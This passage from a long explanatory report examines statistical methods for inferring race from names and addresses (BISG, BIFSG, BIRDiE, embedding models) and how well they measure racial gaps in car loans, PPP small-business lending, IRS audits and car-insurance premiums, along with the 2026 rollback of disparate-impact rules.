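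The model's estimated gap of 50 is correct if dealers in both areas charge Black customers 70 and White customers 20, since those prices produce the averages of 60 and 30. But the averages would be the same if dealers ignored race and charged everyone 60 in the first area and 30 in the second. Black customers would then pay 54 on average and White customers 36, because more Black customers live in the expensive area. The true gap would be 18, and the model would overstate it almost threefold. Fisher and colleagues describe a simulation by Pace with the same pattern, in which the estimates were accurate when a fee depended directly on race but materially biased when it depended on neighbourhood income.

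Baines and Courchane argued that differences between dealers can look like racial differences when a lender adds up all its loans. By contrast, a Chicago Fed article on the same market, based on CFPB records, identified racial animus among dealers as the likely reason Black borrowers paid more. This supports the view that the estimate is accurate, but the analysis relied mainly on the same kind of proxy. Under either view, Black borrowers pay more. The dispute is over how much more, and whether dealers treat individual customers differently because of race.

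Two months before the study appeared, the CFPB defended its method in a 2014 assessment. It acknowledged the overcount, argued that thresholds were worse, and noted that proxy-based statistics were only one factor in its reviews. These points did not answer the study's finding about inflated price gaps. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) later reported that internal memoranda showed senior officials knew the method was prone to significant error and less accurate than others available.

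Baines and Courchane also pointed out that weighting cannot show whom to compensate. In a set of 8.2 million car loans, nearly 6 million borrowers each had less than a 10% chance of being Black. Weighting counted them as 92,636 Black borrowers in total, without identifying which of them were Black. Baines and Courchane wanted the government to leave anyone with a probability below 50% out of its estimates of harm, and to require people to confirm their race before receiving money. Confirmation would reduce payments to the wrong people, but a 50% cutoff would exclude many of the Black borrowers who live in mostly White areas, whom BISG is already most likely to miss.

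### Disparate-impact testing at the end of 2026

In 2018 Congress and the president cancelled the CFPB's guidance on car lending, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B did not change. Executive Order 14281 made a larger change by directing federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed withdrawing its own disparate-impact rules, which also cover mortgages (HUD, 2026).

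The CFPB followed in April with a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. The agency now holds that the credit act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). It had received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

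The CFPB's rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed on 29 October.

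For now, the CFPB could not bring a case like the one against Ally on the same theory. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and Fisher and colleagues note that federal examination guidelines treat gaps measured with proxies as a possible sign of it. But such a gap would now be only a reason to look for evidence of intent. The difference between the two pricing patterns above therefore matters more, because only the first involves treating customers differently by race, and BISG cannot be used to distinguish them.

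Lenders still generally may not ask car buyers their race. Small-business loans are a partial exception because a separate part of Regulation B requires some lenders to collect the race and ethnicity of business owners. In May 2026 the CFPB narrowed that requirement and dropped the data on prices and reasons for denial. The records will therefore include race for some loans but will not show whether borrowers of different races paid different rates.

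## Seven ways of estimating race, tested on small-business loans

Loan records from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), a federal lending scheme for small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, are already public. They give each borrower's name, zip code and, for those who chose to state it, race. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) used 267,212 of these loans to compare seven ways of estimating race on three tasks: labelling individuals, estimating the racial make-up of the borrowers, and estimating gaps between groups in an outcome. The CFPB had left the last task out of its mortgage test. No method did best at all three tasks.

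### The loans and the methods

Six Southern states publish voter files that also combine names, addresses and self-reported race, and researchers often test race estimates on them. Several of the methods already draw on those files. The versions of BISG and BIFSG tested here use name tables from all six states, and Zest AI, a lending-software company, trained its Zest Race Predictor on files from three of them. The loans are a fairer test because a method usually looks more accurate on data it has learned from than on new data.

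The zip codes in the loan data come from business addresses, but the racial make-up of a zip code describes the people who live there. A Black accountant with an office in a mostly White district therefore looks more likely to be White. This probably puts methods that use place at a disadvantage. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez accept the risk because an earlier study of PPP loans, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023), found similar results with business and home addresses.

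The sample also covers only about 2% of the 11.5 million loans in the records, because most owners did not state their race and many of the others borrowed under a company name. The "true" figures below therefore describe people who borrowed in their own name and stated their race, and may not hold for the whole programme.

| Method | Information used | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Surname alone | Surname | Racial shares from the Census surname tables |
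| Zip code alone | Zip code | Racial make-up of the zip code's residents |
| BISG | Surname, zip code | Bayes' theorem combines the two |
| BIFSG | First name, surname, zip code | BISG with an extra term for the first name |
| Zest Race Predictor | First name, surname, zip code | Machine-learning model trained on voter files from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina |
| NamePrism | First name, surname | Machine-learning model that sorts names into 39 nationality classes, which then map to US racial groups |
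| BIRDiE | Surname, zip code, outcome | Statistical model that starts from BISG and corrects the gap |

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez used hard assignment for the first six methods, assigning each borrower to the most probable group. They used BIRDiE only to estimate gaps, because that is its purpose.

### Labelling individuals

The measure for this task was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

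F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect method scores 1, and a method with poor precision or recall scores low. BIFSG had the best overall score, whether the average weighted each person or each group equally. It also scored highest for White and Black borrowers. For Hispanic and Asian borrowers, the best method used surname alone, without first name or location.

Zip code alone identified Black borrowers better than surname alone did, while surname worked better for Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Black and White Americans are more segregated from each other than other groups are, so an address is a better clue to whether someone is Black. Their surnames overlap heavily. *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing* (Appel, Borden and colleagues) traces this overlap to slavery, when many Black people adopted or had to take their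 owners' surnames. Hispanic and Asian families more often have surnames that few other Americans share.

When a surname points strongly to one group, an address adds little information and can make a correct label wrong. In the CFPB's mortgage test, which used home addresses, surname alone did almost as well as BISG for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Here it did better than BISG, perhaps partly because the addresses were those of businesses.

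The two machine-learning methods did not improve on BIFSG overall. Zest Race Predictor scored about the same as BISG for most groups but noticeably lower for Asian borrowers. NamePrism came second for Hispanic borrowers but scored only about 0.2 for Black borrowers. Its developers had trained it on names from email and Twitter to recognise nationality, and African Americans and English people share surnames such as Johnson. More than 170 papers had cited NamePrism by April 2026.

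### Estimating the racial make-up of the borrowers

Of the borrowers, 56% identified as White, 24% as Black, 9% as Hispanic and 8% as Asian. All six methods overestimated the White share and underestimated the Black share. Zest Race Predictor and BIFSG came closest, each underestimating the Black share by a few percentage points. NamePrism's estimates were by far the furthest off, at 83% White and 3% Black, so it correctly identified at most about one in eight Black borrowers.

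The error is partly due to hard assignment, which puts most people with ambiguous names and addresses in the largest group. The Census tables are probably another cause. About 12% of adults in the national population are Black, half the share among these borrowers, so the estimated probability of being Black will tend to be too low. The mismatch was in the opposite direction in the CFPB's mortgage test, where BISG overcounted Black applicants. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, recommend replacing the national racial shares with those of the group under study when the analyst knows or can estimate them.

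*Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) reports the same undercount in scientific publishing, where a probability threshold leaves too few Black authors in data on US scientists.

### Estimating gaps in the use of fintech lenders

The outcome for the third task was whether a borrower got the loan from a fintech lender, such as Kabbage or Lendio, instead of a traditional bank. According to the published counts, 37.5% of Black borrowers used a fintech lender, compared with 30.2% of Asian, 26.5% of Hispanic and 8.8% of White borrowers.

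| Groups compared | True gap (percentage points) | Closest estimate | Furthest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black–White | 28.6 | BIRDiE | Surname alone |
| Asian–White | 21.4 | BIFSG | Zest Race Predictor |
| Hispanic–White | 17.6 | Zip code alone | BIFSG |
| Black–Hispanic | 11.0 | NamePrism | BIFSG |
| Black–Asian | 7.3 | NamePrism | BISG |
| Hispanic–Asian | −3.7 | Surname alone | Zest Race Predictor |

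Some methods reversed the differences between groups. According to BISG, BIFSG and Zest Race Predictor, Hispanic borrowers used fintech lenders more than Asian borrowers did, although they used them less. According to BIFSG, Hispanic borrowers also used fintech lenders the most, although the true rate was 11 points higher for Black borrowers than for Hispanic borrowers.

BIFSG also overestimated the Hispanic–White gap by more than 40%. All three errors would follow if the borrowers it labelled Hispanic used fintech lenders more than Hispanic borrowers in general. This could happen if some of them were Filipinos with Spanish surnames, or if the Hispanic borrowers it missed went to traditional banks.

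The method with the best labels gave the worst estimates of two gaps. NamePrism had the worst labels for Black borrowers but gave the best estimates of two gaps, including the Black–Hispanic gap, which BIFSG had reversed. NamePrism's F1 score and small number of Black labels imply that most of the people it labelled Black were Black. If they were fairly typical of Black borrowers, their fintech rate would be close to the true rate for the group, however many others the method missed. NamePrism labelled most of the Black borrowers it missed as White. At least three in ten of the people it labelled White were not White, which would have raised that group's apparent fintech rate. That fits NamePrism's weaker results on all three gaps involving White borrowers, including an underestimate of about 30% for the Hispanic–White gap.

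A method's accuracy on individuals is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on gaps, which also depends on whether the people it misclassifies differ from the rest. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG's errors for Black Americans shrank measured gaps in small-business loan approval by 43%, but in Baines and Courchane's mortgage data, BISG inflated the Black–White gap.

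### How BIRDiE corrects the gap

Weighting does not solve the problem either. Suppose a neighbourhood has only Black and White residents, 100 with surname A and 100 with surname B. According to BISG, people with surname A are 10% likely to be Black and people with surname B are 60% likely. Suppose 40% of Black residents and 10% of White residents use a fintech lender, whatever their surname. The analyst, who cannot see race, observes that 13% of people with surname A and 28% of people with surname B use one.

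Weighting gives every person with surname A the same split between the two groups, even though the fintech users among them are more likely to be Black. The estimated rates come out at 25.9% for Black residents and 17.6% for White residents, a gap of 8 points when the true one is 30. McCartan and colleagues give the general formula for the error in a group's weighted rate:

error = −(average covariance of outcome and group membership among people with the same surname and place) / (group's share of the population)

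In the example, the error for Black residents is −14 points (25.9% minus 40%). The error is zero only if, on average, race makes no further difference to the outcome among people who share a surname and a place. If one group has the higher rate within every surname and place, weighting always understates the gap between the groups.

BIRDiE, short for Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation, replaces that condition with another. It allows race to affect the outcome directly, but assumes that surname says nothing more about the outcome once race and place are known. For any surname s in place g, the following then holds:

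observed rate for s in g = sum over races r of (rate for r in g) × P(r | s, g)

The analyst can calculate the left-hand side from the data, and BISG supplies the probabilities. Only the rates for each race are unknown. The example gives two equations:

0.9 × White rate + 0.1 × Black rate = 13%

0.4 × White rate + 0.6 × Black rate = 28%

The only solution to these equations is 10% for White residents and 40% for Black residents, which are the true rates. Surname serves here as a statistical instrument for race, meaning that it is related to race, and to the outcome only through race. Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a handful of racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE fits all the equations approximately, keeps every rate between 0 and 100%, and can pool information across places where data are sparse.

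BIRDiE also updates each person's race probabilities using the outcome. For someone with surname A who used a fintech lender, the probability of being Black rises from 10% to 31%. Weighting by the updated probabilities gives the same gap as BIRDiE's own estimate.

BIRDiE compares people with different surnames in the same place, so it could in principle distinguish the two pricing patterns in the car-loan example. Markups would vary with surname within an area if dealers charged Black customers more, but not if they charged everyone in the area the same markup.

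McCartan and colleagues illustrate the condition with White voters named Smith and Thomas who live in the same area and should be equally likely to favour a given party. The condition would fail for turnout if campaigns chose whom to contact by surname, or for hiring if employers rejected applicants because of their names. Weighting is the better choice where a decision-maker sees only a name and an address, since race can then affect the decision only through those two signals. An analyst therefore needs to know something about how the outcome came about before choosing a method.

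### What BIRDiE found among voters and taxpayers

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file, where the share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. Weighting voters by their BISG probabilities gave an estimated gap of 16.8 points. Assigning each voter to their most probable group gave 26.5 points, even though that group was correct for 76% of voters. BIRDiE started from the same probabilities and gave about 49 points.

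They then used it to study the US mortgage interest deduction, which critics argue favours White taxpayers. No reference labels exist for this question because the tax authority does not record race. Homeowners can deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income only if they itemise their deductions, and about 90% of taxpayers do not. The estimates below come from 17.1 million tax returns for 2019.

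| Taxpayers | Share claiming the deduction | Average deduction among claimants | Average across all taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.6% | $13,500 | $1,400 |
| Black | 6.5% | $9,700 | $600 |
| Hispanic | 4.6% | $13,000 | $600 |
| Asian | 12% | $17,300 | $2,100 |

Differences in who has a mortgage can account for the lower share of Black claimants, but not for the Hispanic figure, which is 2.5 points lower than it would be if Hispanic mortgage holders claimed as often as White ones. Asian taxpayers claimed more often than their rate of mortgage holding would predict. The North Carolina test supports the Black and Hispanic estimates, though on a different outcome, and the Asian estimates are less secure.

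### Why BIRDiE did worse for Asian borrowers

On the PPP loans, BIRDiE's estimates were within a few points of the true gap for every pairing of White, Black and Hispanic borrowers. It ranked first of the seven methods for the Black–White gap and second for the other two. It ranked fourth for each of the three gaps involving Asian borrowers.

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez attribute this to country of origin. Economic circumstances differ widely between Asian communities, and a surname often indicates which one a borrower belongs to. Borrowers named Patel and Nguyen may both be almost certainly Asian but belong to communities that borrow in different ways. Surname then helps predict the outcome even after race and place are known, so BIRDiE's condition fails.

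BIRDiE can wrongly attribute differences between national-origin groups to race. Suppose business owners named Nguyen use fintech lenders more than owners named Lee, a surname common among Asian, White and Black Americans. BIRDiE would attribute the difference to the larger share of Asian people among the Nguyens, even if it arose because Vietnamese owners use these lenders more than Korean or Chinese owners do.

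McCartan and colleagues had anticipated the problem and proposed sorting surnames into groups by likely origin and estimating rates within each group. When they did this for North Carolina's voters, using nine groups, the estimated registration rates moved by 1 point on average and 3.6 at most. But only about 2% of the voters there are Asian, and the main comparisons were between White voters and Black or Hispanic ones. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez ran BIRDiE with surname and zip code only, so it is unclear how much grouping surnames would have helped with the loans.

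### When the direction of a gap is reliable

*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, was more reassuring about the direction of gaps. It compared several kinds of estimate with the race that Uber riders had stated and agreed to let researchers use. The methods included BIFSG, a program that predicts ethnicity from names, and a method based on the neighbourhoods where trips began and ended. The outcomes included exposure to pollution and iPhone use. According to Appel and colleagues, whose co-author Dan Svirsky also worked on the Uber study, the methods disagreed about the size of the gaps, but at least four of the five agreed on the direction for each outcome.

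The two results can be reconciled because an error of several points can reverse a small gap but only distorts a large one. The sign reversals in the loan data affected gaps of 3.7 and 11 points between two minority groups. The gaps between White borrowers and everyone else were at least 17.6 points, and the methods gave different sizes for them.

Appel and colleagues recommend running several methods side by side, partly because each detects different things. Estimates based on location did better at showing unequal exposure to pollution, while estimates based on names are better suited to finding discrimination based on names. In the loan data, this approach would have exposed the Black–Hispanic reversal, because only BIFSG produced it. It would have helped less with the Hispanic–Asian gap, which three of the seven methods reversed. Those three all combine surname with zip code, so their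 agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be.

### Language-model embeddings for rare surnames

Other researchers have tried to improve the estimates that all these methods use. When a surname is missing from the Census list, standard BISG uses the national racial make-up instead, so the estimate depends on address alone. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, April 2026) examined two million voters in North Carolina and Florida, about 12% of whom had unlisted surnames. Hispanic voters made up 31% of that group, compared with 10% of voters with listed surnames.

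Dasanaike and Imai's solution uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from text so that similar texts get similar numbers. They computed an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each of the 156,620 surnames in the 2020 Census list and trained a small neural network to predict a surname's racial shares from its embedding. The network can then estimate shares for a surname that is not on the list, based on how closely it resembles others. A second version adds first names, using a Census table that became available only in April 2026. A third treats the first, middle and last names as one text. They trained it on two million voters in four other Southern states, which kept the training data separate from the test data.

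The table shows the average error in the estimated racial make-up of a census tract, in percentage points, for voters with unlisted surnames.

| Group | North Carolina: BISG | Surname embedding | Full-name embedding | Florida: BISG | Surname embedding | Full-name embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| Black | 10.0 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
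| Hispanic | 12.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Asian | 6.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The full-name version more than halved the error for Hispanic and Asian voters in North Carolina. Across all voters the gains were small, because most surnames were already on the list. For example, the error for Black voters there fell from 7.9 points to 7.5. A simpler rule might also achieve part of the improvement, because Dasanaike and Imai's examples of missing surnames include hyphenated ones such as Martinez-Vega, which the CFPB would have looked up under Martinez.

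For voters with unlisted surnames, standard BISG was least accurate about Black and Hispanic people in the richest tracts, and embeddings reduced that pattern considerably. Errors that track income distort measured gaps in lending, so this reduction may be more valuable than the gain in average accuracy. Embeddings do not help with a prosperous Black applicant named Smith, because that surname is already on the list. Dasanaike and Imai did not test whether their estimates bring measured gaps closer to the true ones, but they designed the estimates so that an analyst can use them in BIRDiE in place of the ordinary BISG probabilities.

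## Measuring racial gaps with estimated race in tax audits and car insurance

BIRDiE's single estimate of a gap depends on its assumption about surnames. An analyst who cannot defend that assumption can calculate two estimates that tend to err in opposite directions and report the range between them. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) did this for audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The study appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025.

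### The gap in audit rates

The team, which included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, had about 148 million individual tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited 780,627, or 0.53%. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so the team used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, based on first name, surname and census block group. All three were available for 73% of returns, and for the rest the team used whichever were available. For married couples who filed jointly, they estimated only the primary filer's race.

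They then calculated the audit gap in two ways, by weighting and by regression. Regression fits a straight line to the relationship between that probability and audits, then compares the audit rates the line predicts at probabilities of 0 and 1. The CFPB's model in the Ally case also used the probabilities directly in a regression.

| Method | Black taxpayers audited | Non-Black taxpayers audited | Gap (percentage points) |
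|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 |
| Regression | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 |

By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. The results for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 were similar.

### Why the two estimates can enclose the true gap

Let Y be 1 if the IRS audited a taxpayer and 0 otherwise. Let B be 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 otherwise, and let b be the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. Let D be the true gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers. The argument requires b to be calibrated, which means that 30% of taxpayers with b = 0.3 are Black, and likewise for every other value of b.

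Each gap is then a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, divided by a variance, which measures how much one quantity varies:

true gap D = Cov(Y, B) / Var(B)

weighted gap = Cov(Y, b) / Var(B)

regression gap = Cov(Y, b) / Var(b)

The two estimates have the same numerator. Probabilities vary less than the zeros and ones they stand for, so Var(b) is smaller than Var(B), and regression gives a larger gap than weighting unless both gaps are zero.

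To find the error in the weighted gap, split the covariance of audits and race into a part that the probability captures and a part that remains among people with the same probability:

Cov(Y, B) = Cov(Y, b) + E[Cov(Y, B | b)]

Here E[...] is an average over all values of b. Dividing by Var(B) and rearranging gives:

weighted gap = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

For the regression gap, split the covariance of audits and probability by people's actual race instead:

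Cov(Y, b) = D × Var(b) + E[Cov(Y, b | B)]

Dividing by Var(b) gives:

regression gap = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Weighting underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. Regression overestimates the gap if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher estimated probability of being Black. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. It also lies between them when both conditions are reversed, but regression then gives the lower estimate.

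In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each, and the analyst knows only each neighbourhood's racial make-up and number of audits.

| Neighbourhood | Estimated probability of being Black | Black taxpayers audited | Non-Black taxpayers audited | All taxpayers audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastgate | 80% | 40 of 800 (5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 46 of 1,000 |
| Westgate | 20% | 8 of 200 (4%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 24 of 1,000 |

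In total, the tax agency audits 48 of the 1,000 Black taxpayers and 22 of the 1,000 others, so the true gap is 2.6 points. Weighting gives an audit rate of (0.8 × 46 + 0.2 × 24) / 1,000, or 4.16%, for Black taxpayers and 2.84% for the others, a gap of 1.3 points. The regression gives a gap of 2.2 / 0.6, or 3.7 points, because the audit rate is 2.2 points higher in Eastgate and the estimated probability of being Black is 60 points higher there. The true gap lies between the two estimates because both conditions hold. Within each neighbourhood the agency audits Black taxpayers more, and within each race it audits Eastgate residents more.

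If the neighbourhoods' audit rates are swapped, the agency audits 4% of Black and 2% of non-Black taxpayers in Eastgate, and 5% and 3% in Westgate. The true gap is now 1.4 points, but weighting gives an estimate of 0.1 and regression 0.3. Both estimates are too small because, within each race, people with a higher probability of being Black now face fewer audits. An analyst who reported that the gap was between 0.1 and 0.3 points would be wrong, and could not detect the mistake from the audit totals.

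In the earlier car-loan example for the Ally case, regression gave the true gap if dealers priced by race, and weighting would have given it if they priced by area. These two explanations of the pricing therefore correspond to the two ends of the range.

### The check against self-reported race

Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both conditions to hold for tax audits. Black adults are less likely to be married, and unmarried taxpayers may be audited more over the children they claim. Names and addresses do not fully capture these differences in family structure. Some research also links distinctively Black names to lower incomes among Black Americans, and the IRS audits some lower-income groups more heavily.

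To test the conditions, the researchers matched tax records to North Carolina's voter file. Both covariances were positive among the roughly 1.6 million matched taxpayers, and stayed positive when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population. Data from six other states gave substantially similar results. The table compares the gap among matched taxpayers, based on self-reported race, with the national estimates. All figures are in percentage points. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a payment to low- and middle-income workers.

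| Taxpayers | Weighting, nationwide | Regression, nationwide | Self-reported race, North Carolina, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| EITC claimants | 1.95 | 2.89 | 2.39 |
| Everyone else | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

For all taxpayers and for EITC claimants, the gap based on self-reported race falls inside the range. For taxpayers who do not claim the EITC, it lies above the range, as in the swapped example. The covariance in that group was close to zero, so the data did not clearly support the condition under which regression gives an upper limit. The range of 0.10 to 0.18 is therefore a poor guide to the gap among non-claimants.

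The match for all taxpayers depends heavily on the weights. The gap in North Carolina was 0.84 points before reweighting, near the bottom of the national range, and moved near the top afterward. When the team recalibrated the probabilities against a voter file reweighted to match the country, the national range widened to between 0.74 and 1.54 points. When they estimated race from address alone, it was 0.70 to 1.74 points. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the original range suggests, but every estimate shows the IRS auditing Black taxpayers more.

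### How little names and addresses establish alone

The range is this narrow only because of the two conditions. In a 2022 paper on assessing fairness with an unobserved protected class, Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed that, without such assumptions, data on outcomes and proxies are generally consistent with many different gaps. They also worked out how to calculate the full range of those gaps.

The invented neighbourhoods show how wide that range can be. The analyst knows that the agency audited 46 people in Eastgate and 24 in Westgate, but doesn't know their race. Each neighbourhood has at least 200 Black and 200 non-Black taxpayers, so all 70 people audited could be Black, or none of them. The audit rate for Black taxpayers could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 7%, and the gap anywhere from −7 to +7 points. A better proxy would narrow this range, but more taxpayers would not, because the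 range comes from missing data on race rather than a small sample. If neighbourhood identified race perfectly, with everyone in Eastgate Black and no one in Westgate Black, the gap would be exactly 2.2 points.

When Elzayn and colleagues applied this approach to the tax data, they could not tell whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. Rare outcomes such as audits are especially difficult because nearly all of the few people affected could belong to either group. The conclusion that Black taxpayers face more audits therefore depends on evidence from the voter file about how audits relate to race and to the proxy.

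### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

In the team's main calculation, 70% to 73% of the gap came from differences in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers who claimed the EITC, although other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. Black taxpayers were also more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audited 1.45% of claimants, compared with 0.31% of other taxpayers. That difference in claiming accounted for only about a fifth of the overall gap. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than 4 percentage points.

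Automated systems select most of the EITC returns that are audited, and race is not one of their inputs. Elzayn and colleagues therefore looked for a cause of the racial gap in what the systems were designed to find. A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. Public documents describe it as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for refundable credits, which the government pays out even when they exceed the tax owed.

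Ordinary audits are a poor basis for testing other selection rules because they reveal errors only on returns the IRS has already chosen. The team instead used the EITC returns among 71,878 randomly selected audits from 2010 to 2014, ranked them by different criteria, and simulated auditing the top 1.45%. The rates below come from weighting.

| How the IRS chooses whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
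|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaim of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

If the IRS had audited the claimants who underpaid most, it would have audited non-Black claimants more than twice as often as Black ones. Targeting overclaimed credits instead would have led it to audit Black claimants more often. The rule based on predicted overclaims also came closest to the actual audit rates, which supports the explanation that targeting overclaims contributed to the gap. However, the IRS keeps the details of its own models confidential.

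Targeting overclaimed credits finds different mistakes from targeting total underpayment. Of the returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80% listed a child or other dependent the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Of those with the largest total underpayments, 86% understated business income, and some came from people whose true incomes were too high for the credit. An estimated 27% of Black claimants made an error about a dependent, compared with 16% of others. One likely reason is that a person who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child. Non-Black claimants were about twice as likely as Black claimants to be among the top tenth of those who understated business income.

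Prediction errors widened the gap from 1.08 points, when the simulation used true credit overclaims, to 1.75 points, when it used predicted ones. The IRS uses birth records to help judge whether a taxpayer may claim a child, and the records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack information about the father.

Changing the target would make the average audit more expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, and the share of audits involving such income would rise from 3% to 93%. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but in the short term the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

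### The tax agency's response

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, sent the Senate initial findings from the agency's own research and asked for more time to establish the causes. He later confirmed the disparity and the role of EITC audits, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel*.

In a letter that September, the IRS (2023) reported that it had changed how its automated risk scores used information about where children live, and that it was piloting two other ways of choosing EITC returns. In the same letter, quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants*, the agency promised to substantially reduce the number of mail audits focused on refundable credits. Fewer such audits would reduce the gap in percentage points even if the ratio between Black and non-Black audit rates stayed the same. Changing who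 is chosen for the remaining audits would require changes to the selection model.

Two years later, it was still unclear how the IRS would measure its progress on racial disparities in EITC audits. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general that oversees the agency, recommended that it define such measures. The IRS had drafted a template for monitoring completed audits but had not decided how to calculate audit coverage.

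### Why hard assignment depends on the cut-off

Elzayn and colleagues used probabilities throughout, but they also tested labelling everyone above a cut-off probability as Black. The results below come from the North Carolina taxpayers.

| Cut-off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 68% |
| 75% | 77% | 47% |
| 90% | 86% | 29% |

A higher cut-off also changes which Black taxpayers the analyst counts. At 90%, most of those counted have distinctive names or live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and their outcomes may differ from those of the Black taxpayers left out.

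*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) summarises a 2019 analysis of this problem by Chen, Kallus and colleagues. Chen's team found that measured gaps were highly sensitive to the cut-off, which is chosen arbitrarily. They also distinguished errors caused by differences between places from errors that arise within places. For example, the measurement can exaggerate a racial gap if mostly Black areas are poorer, but understate it if a lender favours minority applicants within each area.

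A hypothetical example shows why no cut-off reliably gives the right gap. Three neighbourhoods of equal size are 90%, 60% and 10% Black, and everyone in a neighbourhood is labelled Black if its Black share is above the cut-off. In one scenario, audit rates depend only on the neighbourhood and are 5%, 3% and 2%, respectively. In the other, they depend only on race and are 5% for Black residents and 2% for everyone else. The gaps are in percentage points.

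| What determines the audit rate | True gap | Measured gap, 50% cut-off | Measured gap, 75% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Race only | 3.00 | 1.95 | 1.65 |

With the 50% cut-off, the measured gaps in the two scenarios are nearly identical, although one true gap is almost twice the other. Raising the cut-off makes the measured gap larger in one scenario and smaller in the other. An analyst who tries several cut-offs will see that the result is unstable, but cannot treat the highest or lowest figure as a limit on the true gap.

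### Car-insurance premiums in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues studied how hard assignment, which places each person in their most probable racial group, affects the measured gap in insurance prices. They used BIFSG to assign groups to 1,851,858 North Carolina voters with driving licences who lived in the 100 zip codes with the most voters.

The prices came from the comparison website CarInsurance.com, which listed average monthly premiums from up to six insurers for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and minimum cover on a 2017 Honda Accord. The researchers gave each voter the average for their zip code, age and gender, rather than the premium that voter actually paid. Two voters of the same age and gender in the same zip code always have the same premium in the study, so any racial gap must come from differences in where people live, their age or their gender.

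The labels for Black and White voters break down as follows.

| Self-reported race | Labelled Black | Labelled White |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 280,480 (73.9%) | 140,072 (10.7%) |
| White | 82,036 (21.6%) | 1,126,267 (86.1%) |
| All other groups | 17,165 (4.5%) | 41,613 (3.2%) |
| Total | 379,681 | 1,307,952 |

The figures of 73.9% and 86.1% measure precision, though Xin and colleagues call them "accuracy" and describe them as relatively high. Recall for Black voters was lower, at about 65%. BIFSG labelled 280,480 of the 433,825 Black voters in the file as Black and most of the others as White.

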